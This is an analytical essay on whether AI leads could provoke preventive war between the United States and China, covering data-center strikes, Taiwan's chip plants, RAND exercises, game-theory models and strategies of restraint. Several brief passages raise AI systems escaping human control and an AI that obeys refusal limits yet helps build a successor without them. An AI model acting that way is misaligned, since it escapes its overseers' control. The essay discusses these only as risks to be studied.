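These cases are weak evidence of whether a state that is behind would dare to attack. Israel and the United States were much stronger than their targets, and neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, the weaker state would be attacking a stronger one that could destroy it.

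### Data centers as targets in the 2026 Iran war

A weaker state has already attacked data centers in wartime. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The attack took down two of the three separate zones in one of Amazon's cloud regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps had outages. Amazon said it expected recovery to be "prolonged," according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

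*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the attacks were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, where it uses Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of this work.

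Iran's attack on the data centers weakens Wildeford and Delaney's argument from custom, at least in wartime, but it was not an example of MAIM. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop the United States from building a better model. The centers mostly served ordinary customers in the Gulf. Sam Winter-Levy, who doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, told reporters that attacks on data centers would become more common as AI became more important, and would not be limited to the Middle East.

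### What CNAS recommended

Six months later, headlines suggested that CNAS wanted to bomb China's data centers. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, says that CNAS's August report suggested such strikes. A more careful *South China Morning Post* headline, reposted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, said that the United States had been urged to "consider" them.

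CNAS itself recommends "a scenario exercise" on possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI program. None of the report's nine recommendations mentions a military strike. The headlines had some basis in Stokes's remarks about strikes at the online event. According to the *South China Morning Post*, Stokes also said that agencies including the Defense Department should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Planning an exercise and assessing intelligence both fall far short of proposing an attack.

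Several of the recommendations apply to particular phases of the competition. While both countries are pursuing AGI, CNAS wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI, track the inputs to AGI and watch for important performance thresholds. It also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with China, which became easier to arrange after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The exercise on intervention matters most when China is about to reach AGI. CNAS also recommends being ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. If both countries have AGI, the recommendations to cushion its social effects and offer other countries democratic alternatives would still apply.

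The report also covers what a lagging state might do to a rival that already had AGI. According to a passage that Wilkins quotes, the lagging state could try to sabotage the rival's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But when the United States is the one behind, the formal recommendation is to copy the technology. Copying makes sense for a country that expects to be able to catch up, but it would make much less sense if China's first AGI system were about to make catching up permanently impossible.

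### Taiwan's chip plants

A state that is behind could also try to slow the leader by cutting off its supply of chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. China claims the island, and American export controls already deny Chinese companies the best chips made there. A blockade or war that stopped production would therefore hurt American AI more directly than Chinese AI, and China would not have to attack data centers in the United States. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

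This danger depends partly on how long China expects the American lead to last. If China expects to remain a few months behind, or to catch up using its own chips, stopping production in Taiwan would gain it little in AI. If it expects an intelligence explosion in the United States, stopping production becomes a way to slow its rival. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, and a software-driven explosion would not need new factories, so a cutoff after the explosion had begun might come too late to matter. China would have to act early, when the evidence that the lead would compound was still weak.

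China may also have a closing window of opportunity. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, and the more it makes there, the less American AI will depend on Taiwan. This protects the United States in the long run, but it also gives China a reason to act sooner. American officials could become more anxious too, since they might see any Chinese pressure on Taiwan as an attempt to cripple their AI industry.

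China has strong reasons not to attack Taiwan. A war could bring in the United States, would badly damage China's economy, and might destroy the island's chip factories or leave them useless without foreign equipment and expertise. Fear of American AI is unlikely to outweigh all this by itself, but it could combine with the reasons China already has for wanting the island. In Levy's view, the preventive motive contributes to wars that also have other causes.

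A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish during such a war. China would then be deciding whether slowing American AI was worth escalating a war rather than starting one.

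## What decision-makers believe about AI leads and how they act in exercises

A Chinese decision to attack Taiwan over AI, or an American decision to strike Chinese data centers, would rest on a forecast of how long the American lead will last. Nobody has measured how fast being ahead lets a country extend its lead or how fast the country behind catches up, so both governments would have to act on what they believed.

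### Power shifts that are hard to see

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argued in their 2014 article "Known Unknowns" that a state may give up a powerful weapon if it expects to be attacked for building it. A state can openly build a weapon that no rival would go to war to stop, so there is no war as long as its rival can see exactly what it is doing. But when the state can hope to finish a weapon in secret, its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

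Suppose the finished weapon would do the rival 40 units of harm, while attacking would do it 10 and would certainly stop the program. The rival does better to attack if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that the program exists. If it attacks whenever it puts the chance at 30 percent, and its estimates are accurate, seven in ten of those targets will have had no program. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to stop weapons programs that turned out not to be active. They also found that more effective attacks can make such mistakes more common. Few states will risk building the weapon if an attack is sure to work, so a suspected state is more likely to have no program.

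Unlike a secret weapons program, AI is being built openly, though outsiders can't see how far the work has come. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. China hasn't attacked this open effort, which by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning means that it doesn't expect a large enough shift in power, or that it thinks a war would do it too much harm.

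A country's AI capabilities are harder for outsiders to measure than its fleet or its uranium. A fleet takes years to build in a shipyard, and inspectors can weigh the uranium at a reactor site, though the British still miscounted German battleships in 1909. Outsiders can see some of the inputs to AI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that large data centers use a lot of electricity and that very few companies make the best chips. But a country can run its models in a data center abroad, and outsiders can't easily tell what a data center is computing. Better algorithms are even harder to see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in the same volume that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to look into both military and commercial secrets.

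A government that could inspect everything would still have to decide what to look for. Participants at a meeting on AGI risk, described in January by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), argued that definitions based on benchmarks are poor guides to strategic danger. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Of these, the ability to automate research matters most for whether a lead will compound, and it is also the easiest for a company to keep secret.

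### Whether faster progress would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that it might be safer to get through the period of uncertainty about AGI quickly. In her view, great powers stumble into crises mainly because they misjudge each other's abilities, intentions and red lines. She attributes the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to this kind of uncertainty. The longer the prospect of AGI remains uncertain, the more chances there are for a similar mistake. Once AGI arrives, it might help prevent such mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

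Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety. They sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that steadied the Cold War, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but it would be preventive war.

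Much of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so faster progress could shorten the period of suspicion by a decade or more. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten. The pace of progress that METR measured in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better than Kreps's.

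Faster progress also makes old information less useful. Suppose a government's information about its rival is three months old. At the pace METR measured, the rival's models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the government thinks, and at three times that pace, about 5.7 times as long. So faster progress could shorten the uncertain period but make each month of it more dangerous.

Kreps argues for openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, but admits that a state counting on a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely, which seems probable. Kreps's case for openness is therefore stronger than her case for speed.

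### What American and Chinese officials seem to believe

Some American officials have treated AGI as potentially decisive for several years. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had government agencies plan for the outcomes of an AI arms race with China, including trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. The newsletter High Capacity describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, shared by key Biden administration officials. They feared that China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first, and this fear became an important reason for controls on chip exports.

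In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program to develop AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought this was too narrow and preferred the Apollo moon program as a model, but agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital. Some panelists at the FAS meeting questioned the idea of a race and warned against treating the competition with China as simple or symmetric.

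Mazarr observes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. That belief gives them little reason to strike now, but they could become much more dangerous if they came to expect China to catch up within a year.

Analysts disagree about how much AGI matters to the Chinese government. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces the interest to a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi Jinping treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. Beijing and several provinces had AGI initiatives from 2020, and a national plan in August 2025 included targets linked to AGI. Brookings, however, describes Americans as obsessed with the race to AGI and Chinese companies as playing a "different game", although those companies are also rushing to build leading models.

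CNAS considered the evidence under four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth was a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Part of the confusion may come from translation. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so an official plan that mentions it doesn't necessarily refer to a system that could replace most human thinking. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, because the Jamestown Foundation's account gives equal weight to spreading AI through the economy.

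The Chinese military seems to have similar practical concerns. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) single out integration as the key to "intelligentization," the military's term for its goal of building AI into the armed forces. A military that thinks this way has some reason to expect that converting a better model into military capability will take a long time. It would be less likely to panic over a better American model, because the Americans would have to integrate it too.

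At a CNAS event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead in AI had not already been more destabilizing. Krejsa said that if he were Xi Jinping and had listened to American AI companies' predictions, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports that the panel largely left the question unanswered, and thinks it shows how differently the American and Chinese governments see AI.

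The simplest answer is that Chinese leaders don't believe the companies' predictions strongly enough to risk a war over them. They may also expect to catch up, or think that the United States could not use its lead against a nuclear power. Any of these beliefs would keep the peace for now, but doubts about AGI could disappear after one striking demonstration, whereas confidence in Chinese nuclear weapons would probably survive it. Public plans and expert commentary can't show which belief matters most, and a government that privately feared a decisive American lead would have good reason not to admit it.

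### Players in a simulated crisis

RAND has examined how people act on such beliefs by running exercises that imitate a meeting of the president's top national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. RAND chooses 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge, and they meet for two hours without having to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. In some runs the participants play senior officials, while in others they draw on their own experience. They respond to a crisis RAND wrote in advance, receive an update, and respond again. Note-takers record the discussion, and the researchers compare several runs of the same scenario.

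*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a threshold it said amounted to AGI and wanted direct government support.

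The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also argued about what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to cut short its normal procedures. Players' views of this advantage also influenced how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

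The players also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI work or hold back China's. Players who were more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players often recommended investing more money and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw opportunities to give AI companies access to classified data, so an aggressive response did not necessarily mean an attack. One would expect these steps from a government that can still hope to win the race, but they could alarm China, especially if the government rushed them and skipped its usual reviews.

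Smith and colleagues also ran another scenario four times, in which a huge cyberattack hit the United States. Players' beliefs again shaped their choices, and they wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped human control. In a real crisis, a government that blamed the wrong culprit could attack a country that wasn't responsible.

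RAND uses these exercises to explore problems whose important factors are still unclear, and they suit that purpose better than prediction. The six runs had at most 16 players each, so fewer than 100 people took part. RAND did not assign beliefs at random, so people who already favored tough policies toward China may also have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The players knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. And since RAND had written China's actions in advance, the exercises give no evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to American haste.

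The scenario also didn't compare short leads with long ones, which would test Huntington's argument directly. Researchers could give many groups the same crisis, telling half of them that China was three months behind and the other half that it was three years behind. If the groups told three months recommended more forceful action, that would support the idea that a fading lead encourages a strike. A second set of groups, with Chinese specialists playing the Chinese leadership, could show whether a short lead reassures the country that is behind.

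### What game theory adds

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple model to explain why belief in a first-mover advantage matters so much. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of AI, its misuse, or a war between great powers.

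A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra benefit a country can expect from improving its chance of winning, and the right side is the extra danger. The table uses invented numbers, with A = 100, x = 0.2 and c = 10. B is 40 when the first-mover advantage is large and 80 when it is small.

| Choices | Large advantage (60) | Small advantage (20) |
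|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 90 each |
| Only one accelerates | 78 for that country, 42 for the other | 86 for that country, 74 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 80 each |

When the advantage is large, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 although they could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the advantage is small, a country that expects its rival to keep to the baseline does better by doing the same (90 rather than 86), but one that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating (80 rather than 74). Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

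A short lead can have the same effect as a small advantage. Suppose being ahead is worth 2 a month and the laggard loses nothing permanent. A seven-month lead is then worth 14, and restraint can last. If governments expect a lead of more than about 17 months, it is worth more than 33 and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. As in the bargaining model, the lead's length matters much less if the leader can make its gains permanent.

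Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same payoffs, and suggest that future work relax this assumption. The table shows that one government's belief in a large advantage is enough to start a race. If Washington believes the advantage is large while Beijing believes it is small, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does. Beijing, expecting this, will accelerate too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

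They also consider countries that choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AGI arrives. Each can then promise restraint and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat is useless if the cheater reaches AGI before anyone notices. With an advantage of 60, and assuming that both strategies are equally beneficial in the meantime, the threat deters cheating if AGI has less than a 56 percent chance of arriving before the other country responds. With an advantage of 600, that chance has to be below 6 percent. Governments that think AGI would be decisive therefore need to detect cheating much faster, and cheating on AI is hard to detect quickly.

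The choice in this model is about speed, so it doesn't directly show when a state would attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer by adding sabotage and preemptive strikes. In its model, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each has a reason to sabotage the other, so both do. The rivalry gets worse if AGI can suddenly produce "wonder weapons", if a first strike is possible, or if the game is repeated.

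Repetition thus makes restraint easier in one model and conflict worse in the other. These results depend on which choices and payoffs the modeler includes, so neither model can predict what the two governments will do. In both models, cooperation becomes possible when AI poses large enough dangers to everyone. In Root's model, these dangers include misuse and the spread of dangerous AI to others.

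### Telling leaders that AI is decisive

Burdette and Demelash concluded that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring an advantage that transforms the balance of power. People who expect AI to have this effect usually want governments to take it seriously. Clark calls this a trap, because experts can either tell policymakers how powerful AI may become and risk making an attack more tempting, or mostly keep quiet and hope that the AI systems themselves bring stability when they arrive.

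Other RAND researchers see the expectation of a decisive AI lead as a danger in itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, warned in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that countries may be more tempted to go to war as they realize that AGI could mean a permanent advantage. He said that talk of bombing data centers is already taking hold in capitals around the world.

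Keeping quiet about AGI is probably the worse choice. Leaders would learn about it in the middle of a crisis, perhaps from a company that wanted their money, as the players in Two Moonshots did. They would have little time to check its claims and no agreed way of talking to the other side. Keeping quiet would also be hard when companies advertise their ambitions to investors every day.

Experts can, however, separate the warning that advanced AI could endanger everyone from the claim that the winner will dominate the world, even though the two are often combined. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the warning corresponds to a larger c, which makes restraint easier, while the claim raises A − B, which makes it harder. The players in Two Moonshots divided along similar lines. Experts who think that leads are likely to be short, or that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, should say so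 as clearly as they would warn about safety.

The fear that AI will escape human control and the fear that a rival will use it to dominate are not entirely separate. A system capable enough to escape human control might also be capable enough to win a war, so evidence for one danger can strengthen belief in the other. A government might also bomb a rival's project because it was convinced the rival was about to lose control of a superintelligence, even if it did not fear American or Chinese domination.

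Telling leaders that AI leads are short can reassure Beijing, but it may also make Washington rush. Analysts can't give each government a different message, because both read the same reports.

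## Promises of restraint, resilience and shorter leads as ways to remove the motive

If no forecast can reassure both governments, they could try to change what a lead allows the leading side to do. The leading side could promise not to use its advantage to destroy its rival, both sides could make themselves harder to hurt, or the leading side could let its rival catch up.

### Promising not to use an advantage

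*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, deals with a severe version of the commitment problem. A rival fears that American AI will become powerful enough to end the rival's existence as an independent state, and the United States wants to convince it that it won't use AI that way. Patell and Guest don't claim that AI could give a country so much power, but a rival that feared this might still consider a preventive war worth the risk. A promise of restraint would change what the rival expected the United States to do with its power, but it wouldn't make the power shift any smaller.

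The United States would be much stronger by the time it had to keep a promise of restraint, so penalties for breaking it that look heavy today might look trivial then. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders took office or because domination became more tempting once it was possible.

A government would prove little about its good faith by making a sacrifice. A government that secretly wanted to dominate its rivals would have even more reason than an honest one to avoid a preventive war, since it would be protecting its chance to dominate, so it would make any sacrifice an honest government would. A public promise is slightly better evidence, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world might not care what others thought of it. In Patell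 and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

They see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be enormous, and economic growth would shrink it relative to the economy. If the American economy grew by 30 percent a year, a deposit worth 5 percent of annual output would equal only 1.3 percent five years later. Chips would also lose value as newer ones replaced them, so the United States would have to keep adding to the deposit.

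A promise not to attack would be most convincing if the United States made itself unable to attack. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, missiles that disable themselves over a rival's territory, and AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country. The rival would have to verify that these limits worked and that the United States had no other weapons or AI systems that lacked them. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. An AI system that obeyed the limits might also help design a successor that didn't.

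Other measures need no technical breakthrough. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Congress could stop the Pentagon from hiding AI-derived weapons programs from all but a few legislators and require earlier notice of covert action. New laws would need careful wording, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours, whereas a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules could also backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire such AI-derived weapons.

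Patell and Guest think each of these measures is weak alone but that several together might be enough. They answer critics who see the measures as a concession to China by arguing that the United States would be protecting itself from a war. But they worry that a rival could use the threat of war to demand further promises.

They think restraint is most practical when a rival is only partly afraid. The rival may doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that Americans would use it to destroy other countries. In their model, a rival that believes a promise still allows for a chance p that the government will turn aggressive later. It holds back as long as

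p ≤ c/V,

where c is what a preventive war would cost the rival and V is what it would lose if the United States used a decisive advantage against it. With invented values of 10 for c and 50 for V, the rival can tolerate a 20 percent chance of aggression. If it also sees only an even chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it can tolerate 40 percent. If it thinks the chance of such an advantage is below 20 percent, it needs no promise at all.

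A temporary advantage helps too, because the promise has to last only until the rival catches up. If an American government has a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk is about 19 percent over four years and 40 percent over ten. The rival with a 20 percent limit would accept a four-year lead but fight over a ten-year one. However, a leader about to lose its advantage has more reason to use it, so the yearly risk might rise toward the end.

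Washington's promises of restraint are easiest to believe while AI still looks unlikely to be decisive, which is when China needs them least. A demonstration of AI capabilities that frightened Beijing would also make those promises less convincing. This is a good reason to start early, with the less demanding measures.

### Restraint as a grand strategy

In *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a different sense, to mean that the United States should rely less on military force abroad and worry less about China's progress in AI. They argue that nuclear deterrence already keeps the country secure, so an AI gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine that security. They want the United States to invest in its data centers, energy and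 supply chains, and to use fewer punitive trade measures. China can retaliate because it controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

This approach mainly weakens the leader's motive. A government that can live with a strong China has less reason to strike before its own lead fades. But the argument depends on nuclear deterrence surviving advanced AI, and it offers China little direct reassurance. Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to try to lead the world in AI, and they favor looser regulation to help American companies grow. They also hope that drones will let the military shrink without losing combat power. Drones would also reduce American casualties, and in the bargaining model a leader that expects to lose less in a war is more likely to start one.

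### Making a lead less useful

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares reassurance with two other ways of preventing attacks on AI projects. A state can threaten to retaliate, or it can protect its projects so well that an attack seems unlikely to succeed. Threats are less effective against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, while protection works even against an unknown attacker.

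Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy based on protection, called AGI Rideout, which draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses quickly against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

A lagging state has less to gain from attacking an AI industry that is harder to damage. Better defenses make a rival's lead less useful and so reduce the shift in power. In the bargaining model, when war lowers each side's payoff by 10, neither state would attack, however long the lead lasted, if defenses limited the fall in the lagging state's chance of winning to 20 percentage points instead of 30.

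The defenses would have to be ready in time. Suppose a leader needs six months to turn better AI into a new kind of attack, and its rival needs nine months to build a defense. If both start at once, the leader has a three-month window. Cutting the rival's time to five months would close it. But if AI then cut the leader's time to two months, a three-month window would open again. A state might be unable to withstand a compounding lead, because each new attack could be ready before the defense against the last one. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, raises the same objection.

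Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which relies on AI progress being gradual. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect both its AI industry and the rest of society. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, each side would constantly threaten to strike first.

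Much of this protection would be useful whatever happens to the American lead. Mazarr expects many of the dangers to come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, and better cybersecurity would help against all of them. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries do this, each will find it harder to see what the other is building. A laggard may also decide to attack before the leader finishes protecting its data centers.

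A more resilient country may even pull further ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explores scenarios in which modest advantages in coping with AI accidents compound into decisive ones. RAND has also proposed a broader Freedom of Action strategy, which *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes as an attempt to keep American options open. The strategy includes emergency plans for crises and technology for verifying agreements, which could help keep the peace. But one of its stated aims is to secure a geopolitical advantage for the United States, so it might not reassure China.

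### Keeping rivals close

The United States could also let China catch up on purpose. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and allow dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calls a monopoly on AI terrible. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of an unrestrained race to have much of a lead, but it fears that a few people could control the "world's only army of superintelligences for some months," which might be long enough to take over the world.

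By slowing progress, Plan A would reduce the gap in ability even if China stayed the same number of months behind. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled only once a year, a country with a seven-month lead would have models that handle tasks 1.5 times as long as its rival's can, compared with 3.9 times at the pace METR measured in 2026. Slower progress would also give the trailing country more time to build defenses.

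*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is currently losing the race. Since China and the United States don't trust each other, they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centers that both could audit. Each could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own as a result. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedures for deciding which uses of computing power to allow. Without them, a dispute over one training run could force a government to choose between giving in and destroying both countries' chips.

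A secret project would also be more dangerous once everyone else had slowed down. If it kept up METR's 2026 pace while other projects took a year to double the length of tasks their models could handle, after that year its models could handle tasks five times as long as the other projects' models could. The project would need many hidden chips, so the deal depends heavily on finding them.

The United States would also have to move from a lead to a tie without becoming more dangerous during the transition. A short but usable lead can make an attack more tempting than a long one does, so a policy that let China catch up only partway could be worse than one that preserved the lead. An American government that chose a tie might not be tempted to attack, but a later one that disagreed with that choice could inherit a shrinking lead.

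Keeping rivals close without slowing them down also gives companies more reason to neglect safety. *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*, from the Harris School of Public Policy, describes research on this problem.

More modest sharing could still help. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy what it can and try to use the technology better. If so, China would harm itself by attacking the laboratories it was learning from. Agreements to share technology would give China more to lose from an attack, though they would also shorten the American lead.

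Anthropic wants a longer lead instead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes American policy as already heading that way, by combining maximum acceleration with denying China chips and technology. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a leader that expects to stay ahead for years has less reason to strike now and has time to delay a model that seems unsafe.

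A long lead doesn't reassure a laggard that expects the leader to use it. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an American lead for the same reasons that Amodei fears a Chinese one. To reassure them, the United States would need to make a promise they could believe for as long as the lead lasted, including under future presidents.
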